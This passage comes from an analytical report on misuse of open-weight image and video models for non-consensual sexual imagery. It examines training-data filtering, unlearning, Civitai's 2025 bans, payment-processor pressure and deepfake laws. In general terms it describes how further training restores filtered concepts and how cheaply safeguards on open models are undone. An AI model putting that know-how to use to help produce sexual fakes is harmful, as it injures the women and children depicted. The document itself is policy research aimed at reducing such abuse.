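Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer NSFW derivatives than version 1.x. It also had about 80 times fewer SFW ones. Since the number of NSFW derivatives is the number of SFW derivatives multiplied by the ratio, the 200-fold fall splits into two factors:

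37,075 / 186 ≈ (75,700 / 930) × (0.49 / 0.20) ≈ 81 × 2.45

The ratio of NSFW to other derivatives fell by a factor of about 2.5, and general unpopularity accounts for the remaining factor of 80. NSFW models fell from 33% to 17% of all derivatives.

If version 2.x had been as popular as version 1.x and had kept its low ratio, it would have had about 15,100 NSFW derivatives, 59% fewer than version 1.x. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but much smaller than the 99.5% in the raw counts.

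Even the 59% is uncertain. The people who stayed with version 2.x were presumably those who minded its limits least, so the ratio partly reflects who left. If version 2 had been popular, it would have attracted some people who minded the limits more, and some of them would have trained the missing content back in.

Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai's images for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". The three searches returned a total of 128 results for version 2.x, at least 179,345 for version 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, so the larger totals are lower bounds, and all three SDXL searches appear to have reached the limit. The researchers don't report SFW image counts for each version, so we can't separate the effect of a version's popularity from that of its share of NSFW images, although we can for the models.

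A model's popularity for NSFW material is also an imperfect measure of abuse. Kamachee and colleagues assume that models popular for NSFW material are popular for NCII too, because searching for NCII would be unethical and possibly illegal. They acknowledge that some models specialise in drawn characters. The assumption looks weaker for images than for video. Cartoon pornography explains much of the lead that SDXL's offshoots hold in counts of misuse derivatives, while likeness models are more common among Flux derivatives.

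### Why did people leave version 2?

If the filter drove users away, it also contributed to the 80-fold fall. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who thought it did, including one who wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content".

Some users surely left for that reason, but the makers of NSFW models were too few to explain the whole shift. They produced a third of the derivatives of version 1.x. If they had all stayed away and everyone else had moved to version 2.x, it would still have had some 75,000 derivatives rather than about 1,100.

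The filter could have driven away others indirectly. Much of the NSFW material on Civitai comes from models not marked NSFW, so someone who trains an ordinary portrait style may still lose users if the base model draws bodies badly. Once part of the community stays with the old version, its add-ons and tutorials stay there too, so a newcomer with no interest in nudity has good reason to choose the old version too.

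The filter also damaged non-sexual pictures. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company loosened the filter, while still excluding adult content, and trained the model further on the larger set. The resulting version 2.1 drew better anatomy and hands. The 2.x count includes its derivatives, so the repair evidently did not bring many users back.

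#### The new text encoder

Stability AI made another large change in version 2 by replacing the text encoder, which turns the user's words into numbers that steer the picture. Version 1 used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on data it did not disclose, and version 2 used OpenCLIP, trained on LAION's public data. Mostaque told users that OpenAI's data contained many celebrities and artists and LAION's did not. Many prompts that had worked in version 1 stopped working, including requests for the style of a popular fantasy illustrator.

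Accounts from the time disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* attributes the losses to choices about training data and labels, and says the missing artists angered users most. But Fortune (2022) reports that Mostaque attributed the NSFW change to data cleaning and the others to the encoder. His explanation fits the technical change better, since a new encoder trained on different captions would have learned different names.

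The encoder may have affected misuse as much as the filter did. The celebrity images of August 2022 depended on a base model that recognised famous names, and version 2 made such images harder to produce even for someone who didn't mind that it drew nudity poorly. Users returned with SDXL, which runs a CLIP encoder from OpenAI alongside an OpenCLIP one. Their return is consistent with the encoder having been a large part of the problem with version 2, although SDXL also made much better pictures.

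#### What the base model could still draw

A direct test of the two versions suggests that the filter reduced version 2.0's ability to produce inappropriate pictures but did not eliminate it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts, mostly written by real users, that tend to produce such pictures. A picture counted as inappropriate if either of two automatic classifiers flagged it.

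| Type of prompt | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual prompts from the benchmark | 35% flagged | 29% flagged |
| All seven categories, including violence and hate | 39% flagged | 40% flagged |
| Neutral requests for the body of a person from a named country | 36% flagged | 12% flagged |

Accidental nudity fell by two thirds in version 2.0, but users whose prompts pointed towards sexual content still got it about as often as before. The classifiers didn't measure how convincing a picture was, so the nudes may have been much less convincing, which would explain the complaints on Reddit.

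The evidence supports the view that filtering had a modest direct effect on the mix of derivatives, and a possibly larger indirect effect through the model's poor reputation. No source separates that indirect effect from the effects of the encoder, the lost artist styles, and the availability of version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier and was already good enough.

### Was SDXL filtered?

The comparison would be stronger if misuse had returned as soon as Stability AI stopped filtering. Kamachee and colleagues infer that it did. They say the company "appears to have reverted" to training on NSFW content with SDXL, but they note that its technical report gives no details on this.

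Stability AI says in *Stable Safety* that it applies "robust filters" to the training data of every version it developed exclusively. Inquirer Technology's *How to try Stable Diffusion XL 1.0* cites an interview in which Joe Penna, the company's head of applied machine learning, said it had filtered SDXL's data for "unsafe" visuals. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* mentions in-house and third-party NSFW classifiers, and reports that a check of part of the current training data against lists of known CSAM found none.

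None of these statements gives a cut-off. Compared with a filter that drops a picture at a detector score of 0.1, one that drops it only when the detector is nearly certain could leave a great deal of nudity in the data. If SDXL had the looser kind, both accounts are partly right, and comparing the three versions means comparing a strict filter with a weak one. A forecaster can learn little from "we filtered the data" without knowing the threshold.

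SDXL had a higher NSFW ratio than Stable Diffusion 1.x, so if its filter was strict, filtering did little to keep the ratio down. SDXL's count may also be too low, because Civitai lists its offshoots Illustrious and Pony separately.

### Ten families of video models

Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in newer releases, using open video generators. They started with the general-purpose open video models that developers had published since the beginning of 2024. They kept every model that Hugging Face users had downloaded over 10,000 times in the month before 8 October 2025, and grouped these into ten families, each from one developer.

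They then looked for places where they could count adult and ordinary use separately. Most of the more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups they examined had no usable search counts. They chose six Reddit forums (three for ordinary AI art and three for sexual material), Civitai, and an archive site, then searched each one for the name of every model family and counted the results.

Each family's ratio is its share of all NSFW results divided by its share of all SFW results. On Reddit, the Wan 2.x family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.08% of the NSFW results and 15.79% of the SFW results, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a family is more prominent in adult communities than expected from its general popularity. These ratios are not comparable with the 0.49, 0.20 and 0.69 for Stable Diffusion, which are ratios of model counts.

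The table sets the results beside the safeguards that each developer reported:

| Family | Share of NSFW results, Reddit | Ratio, Reddit | Ratio, models on Civitai and archive | Ratio, videos on Civitai | Safeguards reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence on data filtering |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data | Licence forbids NCII |
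| HunyuanVideo | 6% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | Licence forbids NCII |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 5% | 0.46 | No data | No data | Licence forbids NCII |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2% | 0.30 | 0.71 | No data | Licence forbids NCII |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Data filtering and tests, by email |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | No data | None |
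| Cosmos | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.83 | No data | Tests for sexual content; licence forbids NCII |
| SeedVR2 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.82 | No data | None |

Two video model families account for 86% of the NSFW results on Reddit. Wan alone accounts for 62% of the NSFW models on Civitai and the archive site, and 94% of the NSFW videos on Civitai. Adult use of video models is therefore as concentrated in a few families as misuse derivatives of image models are.

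Kamachee and colleagues name Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as model families disproportionately used for NSFW content. The evidence is solid only for Wan, which exceeds 1 on all three measures. The other three each exceed 1 on one measure and fall below 1 on the other two, with LTX-Video ranging from 0.04 to 2.33.

Popularity also explains much of Wan's use for sexual videos. Wan accounts for 94% of the NSFW videos on Civitai, but it also accounts for 91% of the SFW ones.

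The counts are rough. "Cosmos" and "mochi" are everyday words, so searches for them can return unrelated posts. The Reddit ratios also vary with the sample. In a side comparison with Grok Imagine, a closed video generator whose operator permits sexual output, Kamachee and colleagues report ratios of 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion, compared with 2.54 and 1.90 in their main results, despite describing the method as the same. Grok's ratio was 0.58, and it had 12.7% of the NSFW results. The ranking of the model families is more reliable than any single ratio.

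### What the developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues read the ten developers' technical reports and licences for five kinds of precaution: filtering adult content from the training data, altering the finished model to suppress it, testing for sexual output, releasing the model in stages, and forbidding NCII in the licence. No developer mentioned altering the model or releasing it in stages. Only two reported any testing, and neither mentioned testing after further training, which many users would use to get sexual output from a model that refuses at first. The researchers also wrote to all ten developers, but only CogVideoX's developer replied, briefly.

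Model families with more reported safeguards don't tend to have less adult use. Mochi's developer reported none, yet Mochi has the lowest ratio on the model sites. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections forbidding NCII, yet it has the largest share of NSFW results on Reddit. The two families with reported tests, Cosmos and CogVideoX, stay below 1 on every measure, but so do four of the eight families without reported tests. With only ten families, which differ in age, quality and purpose, a real effect of safeguards could easily go undetected. Developers may also have used safeguards that they didn't document, or that they documented in other languages, since Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language documents.

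Wan complicates the case for filtering. Its technical report says that Alibaba filtered all the training data using NSFW scores, but gives no further detail. Alibaba did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked for more. The cut-off may have been loose, or the detector may have missed a lot of NSFW content.

A strict filter might also have failed. Many video models can start from a picture that the user supplies, so their training needs to cover how bodies move more than what they look like undressed. Users have also trained large numbers of add-ons for Wan, which a filter on the original data cannot prevent. Without the filter's threshold or the training data, nobody outside Alibaba can tell which explanation is right.

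### Can users put the missing content back?

Mostaque answered this question when users complained about version 2. He told them that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it, and compared the model to a pizza base that users could top themselves by fine-tuning.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how much protection remains once that happens. They filtered out pictures of children instead of adult content, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Testing on abuse imagery would have been illegal, so they measured whether a model could draw a child wearing glasses, which also requires combining two concepts.

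The best of more than 20 automatic methods tested for finding images of children in a dataset found 94% of them. If a training set of a billion images included 50 million with children in them, filtering with that method would leave 3 million of those in the set.

They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked how many attempts a user would need. If a fraction r of attempts succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

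1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 25%, for example, 11 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to succeed with high probability. Filtering made the task harder, but a dozen attempts is a small obstacle when each picture takes seconds to generate. After a little further training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed roughly as many attempts as models without any filter.

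Researchers imitated a perfect training-data filter by choosing a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. No prompt could make the model produce the character. After brief LoRA training, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. The researchers conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

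That conclusion is a little too strong for adult content, which they did not test, and the models they trained themselves were small. But the cartoon experiment is hard to dismiss, because it used a full-sized public model and assumed that the filter had made no mistakes. They propose instead a standard under which changing an open model to do the forbidden thing should take about as much effort as training it from scratch. For Stable Diffusion, that would mean raising the cost from roughly 25 cents towards $600,000.

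Filtering also makes models worse for ordinary uses. In one of the two datasets, the filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds contain children. Women drawn as mothers looked older. Stability AI had a similar problem when its adult filter removed many images of clothed people from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

#### How much does an extra step matter?

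Kamachee and colleagues accept that users can always teach a filtered model to make sexual content, but they argue that filtering still helps because it adds a step. How much the extra step helps depends on who has to take it.

Filtering nudity out of a model's training data does little to stop people who publish misuse derivatives, since nearly all of them make LoRAs and so already train models. One skilled person can also retrain a model for everyone else, as the makers of Pony and Illustrious did when they retrained SDXL for drawn characters. A community that wanted a filtered model badly enough could retrain it to produce nudity. With Stable Diffusion 2 it had no need to, because version 1.5 was available.

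Free websites that run altered copies of a model should matter more for image-editing models, whose users type a request and train nothing. Without such a site, someone who tries to undress a classmate in a photograph and gets a bad result may give up.

#### Unlearning

Developers can also act after training through machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content but keeps its other abilities. This avoids the cost of retraining on cleaner data. Kamachee and colleagues review this research and find most methods brittle, because unusual prompts or a little further training bring much of the content back.

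Newer methods try to make the removal of forbidden content last by preparing the weights so that later training on that content progresses slowly. The most durable result described comes from Abdalla and colleagues (2025), whose model resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on NSFW material and could still learn from harmless pictures.

Such unlearning would stop a casual attempt, and possibly most single attempts, to make a likeness model for sexual use. But a patient person could train for longer. Even a thousand times as much training as an ordinary LoRA needs would cost about $250. Members of a forum could easily split that, and only one of them would have to succeed for everyone to get a copy. Cost would become the obstacle only if unlearning held for thousands of times longer than an ordinary training run. None of the ten video developers reported using unlearning, so there is no record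 of how well it works against real users.

### "The cat is out of the bag"

The usual objection is that safeguards on a new model are pointless while unsafe models are still available, because anyone who can't misuse the filtered release can go back to an older one.

Stable Diffusion is good evidence for the objection. A year after version 2 came out, version 1 was still the most popular model for making explicit imagery, according to a Stanford report covered by Fortune (2023). Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection pointed out that many people had the model on their own machines and said, "We can't take that back." In late 2024, the Partnership on AI case study still described altered copies of version 1.5 as the most popular way to make CSAM in dark-web abuse communities. The 186 NSFW derivatives of version 2.x are therefore almost useless for estimating how much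 abuse Stability AI prevented, because the people who would have made more of them kept using version 1.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can reduce misuse without stopping everyone. Pirated films remain available online to anyone determined to find them, yet removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. Many people who make non-consensual intimate imagery are teenagers with little technical skill, and a small obstacle may be enough to stop them. Kamachee and colleagues add that early releases set habits for a whole community. LAION released the LAION-5B dataset in March 2022 but did not publish a cleaned version until August 2024, by which time developers had trained widely used models on the original.

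The LAION example is a strong reason to take care with the first release, but it also shows how long a careless release lasts, whatever anyone does later.

People move on from old models when better ones appear. By May 2026, most of the misuse derivatives that Wang and colleagues could find were built on SDXL and its offshoots, well ahead of the older versions. Uploads of likeness models also jumped in the month Flux came out. Neither shift would have happened if the old models had been all that abusers wanted. A safeguard on a new model can therefore keep abusers from gaining its improvements in quality or convenience over the best unprotected model, even though they can still use the older ones. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which came out a few weeks after 1.5 and was worse at drawing people, offered hardly any improvement, while Flux and Wan offered a great deal.

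The piracy studies measured what happened when search engines made existing files harder to find. That is much more like a hosting site deleting derivatives than a developer filtering its next model, so the studies offer less support than they seem to.

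## Did removing models reduce the supply?

In May 2025 Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, and such models became much harder to find. About a tenth of them reappeared on Hugging Face, and forum users complained that they couldn't get the ones they wanted. It is less clear that people made fewer sexual images as a result. On three sites where researchers counted posts of sexual fakes, the counts rose in the following months, though better software may explain this.

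### Two rule changes in a month

Civitai tightened its rules twice that spring. The first change, on 23 April, banned subjects including incest, self-harm, fetishes involving bodily fluids, hypnosis, and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed likeness models, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them.

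Civitai's card payment processors had asked for the new categories. Civitai later wrote in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) that it began enforcing the requirement within hours of learning about it.

Civitai lost its card processor despite the April rules. On 20 May it announced that card payments would stop three days later. In an update to *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), it told users that the processor had left a day early, without warning. Users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card.

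The second rule change came on the day the processor left. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned all models and images of real people, famous or private, even if the content was innocent. The ban included fan art of film characters that showed the actor's face. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with "specialist payment partners" and gave itself until the end of the week. It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent.

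| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Civitai bans certain sexual and violent subjects |
| 24 April | An archive site adds hundreds of misuse derivatives from Civitai in one day |
| 28 April | The US House of Representatives passes the Take It Down Act |
| 5 May | A leading forum for sexual deepfakes closes after a service provider drops it |
| 19 May | The Take It Down Act becomes law |
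| 22 May | Civitai's card processor leaves, and Civitai bans models of real people |
| October | Civitai gets card payments back through Stripe |

The likeness models disappeared faster than their users expected. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, followed a Telegram channel whose members made sexual fakes. They urged one another to save as many models as they could, then found that many were already gone. More than 100 people had joined a Discord group to archive the site, but one of them said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up".

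404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another hosting site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues still found 781 misuse derivatives there, but these averaged fewer than three downloads each, compared with an average of 1,549 on Civitai. The two sites may count downloads differently, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

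### Did makers move to the archive site?

Of the misuse derivatives dated April 2025 in Wang and colleagues' collection, 62% were on the archive site, and 79% of those had arrived from Civitai in a single batch on 24 April. The 451 on Civitai itself can make up at most the other 38%, so the month's total was at least 1,180 and the batch at least 580. Wang and colleagues call this a "large-scale migration" and suggest that the new rules changed where developers chose to publish.

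Bulk copying explains the batch better than makers moving to the archive site. All 8,318 of the site's entries in the collection are copies or listings of models from elsewhere, so there is no sign that makers moved there. Makers who decide separately to leave a site also don't all leave on the same day. The number of new misuse derivatives on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

The archive's operator, or someone running a script, probably imported the batch in response to the announcement the day before. Volunteers are a less likely source, because 404 Media reports that the organised archiving effort on Discord began in May. But the archive accepts contributions, and a few hundred accounts supplied its copies on Hugging Face, so one or two enthusiasts could have imported the batch.

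The steady count on Civitai is good evidence against an exodus but poor evidence that the April rules failed. Wang and colleagues collected their data at the end of May 2026, so the 451 and the 446 include only models still on the site a year later, not those Civitai had deleted by then. Civitai's written rules also do not restrict the most common label in the collection, sexualised poses and camera angles, which covers 17,499 of the 23,947 entries.

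These figures also cannot measure the effect of the May ban, because likeness models make up only 4% of the collection and the ban came nine days before the end of the month.

### Where the deleted models went

Wang and colleagues found 997 models on the archive site that Civitai no longer hosted, or 17% of the entries that list Civitai as a source. They describe these models as banned, though some uploaders may have withdrawn their own work. The 17% isn't the share of deleted models that survived, because it leaves out those that nobody copied.

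The archive also depends on Civitai more than its size suggests. Each entry links to the model's page on another site, and 5,764 of the 8,318 also link directly to a file. Of those, 5,680 link to a file on Civitai and 2,099 to one on Hugging Face. If Civitai deletes a model that has no other copy, the archive still lists the model, but nobody can download it.

404 Media traced 5,000 copies of deleted likeness models to Hugging Face, out of at least 50,000 deleted, which gives a rough survival rate of 10% or less. The true rate is probably higher, because the files were matched by digital fingerprint, which changes if someone alters the file, and copies may exist on other sites. Still, the rate is surprisingly low, given that the average likeness model in the count by Hawkins and colleagues had about 430 downloads. Most of the deleted models must still have been on many private disks, but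 few people seem to have been willing to collect the files, rename them and find somewhere to put them.

If archivists saved the most popular models first, the tenth that survived could meet much more than a tenth of the demand. No one has published which models they saved.

Archives clearly matter to the people who still share models. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the study of a 4chan board in early 2026, found that 98.7% of the sexual models shared there went through one archive, and that 63% of the models on it had been deleted from a source site at least once. These figures also cover only models that survived, so they can't show how many the deletions made unavailable.

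### What forum users did next

If likeness models moved from Civitai to forums after the ban, model sharing on the forums should have risen. Medeiros and colleagues come closest to testing this. They collected 813 threads from a 4chan community that makes sexual fakes, covering 9 June to 21 November 2025. Two researchers labelled 400 posts by hand. The team then used keywords to find mentions of LoRAs, base models, guides and file-sharing services in all 282,154 posts. The keyword method scored 0.92 out of 1 on 200 posts held back for checking.

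About 12% of posts mentioned at least one such resource. Mentions rose briefly in July and August, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that people displaced from Civitai may have moved their sharing to 4chan.

The rise is weak evidence of displacement. The data begin 18 days after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level to compare with. June also has only 22 days of data, while July has 31. If the researchers did not adjust their monthly totals, a constant daily rate would make July look 41% higher than June. Displacement might also have happened immediately, in late May, before the data begin.

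The ten busiest named accounts wrote under 3% of all posts and shared LoRAs 797 times, which equals about 6% of the number of posts that mention LoRAs. So they were more active in sharing than in posting generally, but most of the traffic came from anonymous users.

What people wrote is more informative than the monthly counts. In July, a user downloading a model of a celebrity complained that people had had to make new models privately since Civitai's ban, and that models of two other celebrities couldn't be found. In September, another user asked where to get more and learned that one of the best makers shared his work only by torrent because he was American. Medeiros and colleagues followed the community's guides and found torrent links to 156 LoRAs depicting 141 women, whereas Civitai had openly offered models of more than 8,000 identifiable people before the ban. Many of the guides had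 gone offline by the time the researchers finished their paper.

So there was a shortage, at least for people who depended on finding a ready-made model. The same complaint shows that others got round it by training new models.

### Did people post fewer fakes?

Deleting models is meant to reduce the number of abusive images, but the evidence is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after the House passed the Take It Down Act and the deepfake forum closed a week later. It counts weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's adult request board and two other sites, which it doesn't name.

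A simple comparison of posts before and after would confuse the two events with anything else that changed how busy the sites were. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control, an estimate of how many fakes people would have posted if nothing had happened. They took other kinds of pornography on the same site and found the mix that best matched the fakes before the events:

expected posts in week t = w₁ × (posts in genre 1) + w₂ × (posts in genre 2) + …

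The weights w stay fixed afterwards. Suppose the best match is 70% of one genre and 30% of another. If people post 200 and 100 items in those genres in a later week, the expected number of fakes is 170. If people actually post 210 fakes, the estimated effect is 40 extra posts.

Posts of fakes stayed at or above the expected level on all three sites, and the increases lasted. Requests also rose, and in some cases new contributors arrived. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shocks displaced the activity rather than suppressing it. They found no sign that any of the sites was removing material.

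Civitai's ban came about two and a half weeks after the forum closed, within the period the study measured. The study was not designed to examine the ban, but any fall in posts the ban caused was too small to be visible through the end of September.

The method could miss a real reduction if other causes increased the supply by more. It assumes that without the events, fakes would have grown at the same rate as other pornography. They would probably have grown faster, because software for making fakes was improving quickly in 2025 and most of the comparison genres had no similar boost. On one of the three sites, the increase began before either event.

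The study also can't be used to calculate a net total, because it leaves out the posts that stopped when the forum closed. The forum was smaller than its reputation suggested. An earlier count found 48,734 posts with images or videos there, from 1,880 people, while the fakes section of one surviving site has 104,418 posts from 12,151 people. The closure removed a modest part of the supply, and at least some of the forum's users could move to a larger site.

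### Search, convenience and payment

A hosting site can make likeness models harder to get by removing them, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, and training a new model costs almost nothing.

The removals first took away the ability to search for models. On Civitai a visitor could type in a name and see sample pictures, and the makers Maiberg watched sent one another links to the site. A copy called "Test model" on Hugging Face is useless to a stranger without a separate index. The evidence from film piracy fits best here, since legal sales rose when search engines removed links to pirated films that were still online. Deleting likeness models also makes them harder to find, though the files still exist.

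The comparison fails because people have different alternatives when they can't find what they want. Someone who can't find a pirated film may buy it, which is how economists could measure the effect. Someone who can't find a model of an actress may give up, or may use a nudification website or one of the free editing tools that AI Forensics tested. Deleting models could therefore sharply reduce the number of models but only slightly reduce the number of images. Deletion also does little for private people, because there was rarely a public model of them to delete. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 56% of the sexual images and videos depicted people who weren't celebrities. The exact share is uncertain because the software that sorted them was right 88% of the time in a check on 100 images.

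#### How easily do casual users give up?

Nobody has followed casual users from before the ban to after it. The best indirect evidence comes from people who ask others to make an image for them. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 such requests and found a reply that met the request in only 62 cases, or 0.4%, which is surely too low because their classifier tends to miss replies. The 4chan study from 2026 found such replies to 23% of requests on a different board. By either count, most people who asked did not get an image, at least from that forum. Inconvenience still stops some people, though Medeiros and colleagues note that it may also push them to learn the method or pay for an app.

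One nudification app gave users free credits for bringing in customers, and it was the most promoted app of its kind on Reddit. In October 2025 the company behind it reserved the right to cancel these rewards and remove credits. As a result, mentions of the app on Reddit fell sharply, although some users moved to rivals. People who promoted the app for free credits were apparently not very committed to it.

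#### Why payment pressure worked on Civitai

Civitai kept its likeness models even though 404 Media had been reporting on abuse of the site since 2023. Losing card payments led it to remove them within days. Payment companies had this power because Civitai sells memberships and currency. They have much less power over a torrent or an archive that charges nothing.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review earlier attempts to cut off money from harmful sites and find that the effect is usually limited, since sites switch to other advertisers or to cryptocurrency. Civitai also turned to cryptocurrency and bank transfers, but it kept the ban. In October 2025 it got card payments back by launching a service called Civitai Green with the payment company Stripe, and the following month it listed celebrity detection among its checks. Civitai credited Stripe's return to its moderation, which gives it a continuing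 reason to enforce the ban. Maiberg noted that no automatic check can recognise a private person.

Civitai seems to have kept most of its business after the ban. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a tally published on the site, found 12% fewer published images in the first four days of July than in the same days of the previous four months. Four days is a very short sample, and the April rules may have caused some of the fall. In November 2026 the company was still adding to its model-training tools, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Other sites that depend on card payments could probably adopt the same rule without losing most of their business.

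Hugging Face has a different business and faced no comparable pressure. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasts the copied models on its site with an article in which Hugging Face executives had called non-consensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" that must end.

### Which laws reach the models?

Most of the law applies to images rather than models. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites that carry users' content to offer victims a way to have such images removed, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. A likeness model is not an intimate image, so a site could host one without breaking either rule. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Act also does not cover people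 who write tutorials, build the tools or request pictures.

Civitai cited the Act anyway when it deleted its likeness models. So far the Act has affected model hosting only indirectly, through companies that want to avoid being associated with the problem.

Medeiros and colleagues found that some makers on forums had also moved their more extreme pictures to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they believed the law did not cover sharing there. The American who shared only by torrent seems to have reasoned similarly. Others dismissed the law because they had heard of no arrests. So far, there is clearer evidence that the law has changed where some people share than that it has stopped people from sharing.

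The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act (2023) requires websites to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator, began enforcing these duties in March 2025, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that 4chan and one of their two unnamed sites have received formal demands for information. Because the duties depend on existing criminal law, they apply to a model-hosting site only to the extent that the material on it is illegal.

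The European Union has gone furthest towards regulating the tools, and has taken steps to ban "nudifier" systems under its AI Act. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes moves against such apps in both the EU and the UK. Medeiros and colleagues write that the EU measure will not take effect before December 2027, but that date may be wrong. The headline of the news report they cite mentions both a ban on nudification apps and delays to the EU's AI rules, so the delay may apply to the other rules.

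A ban on nudifiers would clearly apply to an app that undresses people in photographs. A likeness model is a harder case because on its own it may produce only clothed portraits. On their own computer, the user combines it with a model that generates sexual images, and neither the hosting site nor the maker of either model can see the result.

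## How much abuse follows from open models?

To learn how many people likeness models harm, researchers have to look at the pictures and at the reports that victims and companies file, because a count of the models doesn't measure harm. Most of the numbers from these sources are rising. But the biggest published rise has almost nothing to do with AI-made pictures, and the biggest outbreak anyone has estimated came from a closed model.

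### Who is in the pictures

Hawkins and colleagues used names to judge the gender of the person depicted by each of 2,083 likeness models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and found that 2,008 of the models (96%) were of women. Models of women received 98.4% of likeness-model downloads on Civitai. The share of models depicting women was similar for Stable Diffusion (95%) and Flux (97%).

Fame is a less consistent pattern among the people depicted. Of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai, 1,165 were tagged Instagram, 504 YouTube, 317 Twitch and 287 TikTok. Not all of these people were celebrities in the usual sense, and at least one had fewer than 10,000 followers.

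Private people make up a larger share of the targets in finished pictures than in models. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the study of a 4chan request board, found that 56% of the sexual images and videos depicted people who weren't celebrities (53% of images and 60% of videos). The researchers counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. The share was higher among requests, with 12,615 of 16,876 (75%) aimed at private people.

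The researchers call this a shift because earlier studies put the share of targets who were private people at only 4.7%. Much of the difference could come from where each study looked. The earlier work covered places where celebrities were bound to dominate, including a forum that allowed no other targets. The study is therefore good evidence that many users target private people when a site lets them, but weak evidence of how fast that share has grown. It has probably grown somewhat, since a single photograph is now enough to target someone.

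Private victims are also harder to notice. The study found 2,700 celebrity victims, and the 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of the celebrity material. Pictures of a private person rarely appeared outside the thread where they were first posted. The sexual likeness models that users shared on the board covered 492 people, nearly all famous women.

Some of the victims are children. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of online child abuse in the United States, says on its page *Generative AI (GAI)* that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made child sexual abuse material in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

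### Which models made them?

The 4chan study is the best attempt so far to trace sexual fakes back to a base model. The researchers ran each synthetic image through a commercial detector that ranks likely source models, and kept the top result. For each video, they tested five frames and used the majority result.

| Material | Items | Most common source | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic images | 13,539 | Stable Diffusion, including SDXL (42.4%) | Flux (15.3%) |
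| Videos | 8,203 | Wan (66.5%) | Hunyuan (7.3%) |
| Photographs with the clothes edited out | 2,363 | Not traced | Not traced |

These four families, all with published weights, account for about 13,900 items, or 58% of the collection. The figure could be too low, because some of the untraced pictures surely came from open models. It could also be too high, because the study doesn't report how often the detector misidentifies the source, and because Wan is also available as a paid hosted service, so some Wan videos may not have come from a downloaded copy.

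The choice of image model supports the idea that shared likeness models contribute to the celebrity material. Users made 36.4% of the celebrity images with SDXL but only 18.2% of the images of private people, and SDXL was also the most common base for the LoRAs they shared on the board. For videos, Wan was the most common model for both groups, at 61% and 71%. A video model can start from one photograph, so users don't need a likeness model.

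The choice of site matters more than the detector's errors. 4chan attracts people who run software at home and trade files, while customers of nudification apps have less reason to post there. A study of 4chan will therefore tend to find images made with open models, just as a study of Grok can only find images made with Grok.

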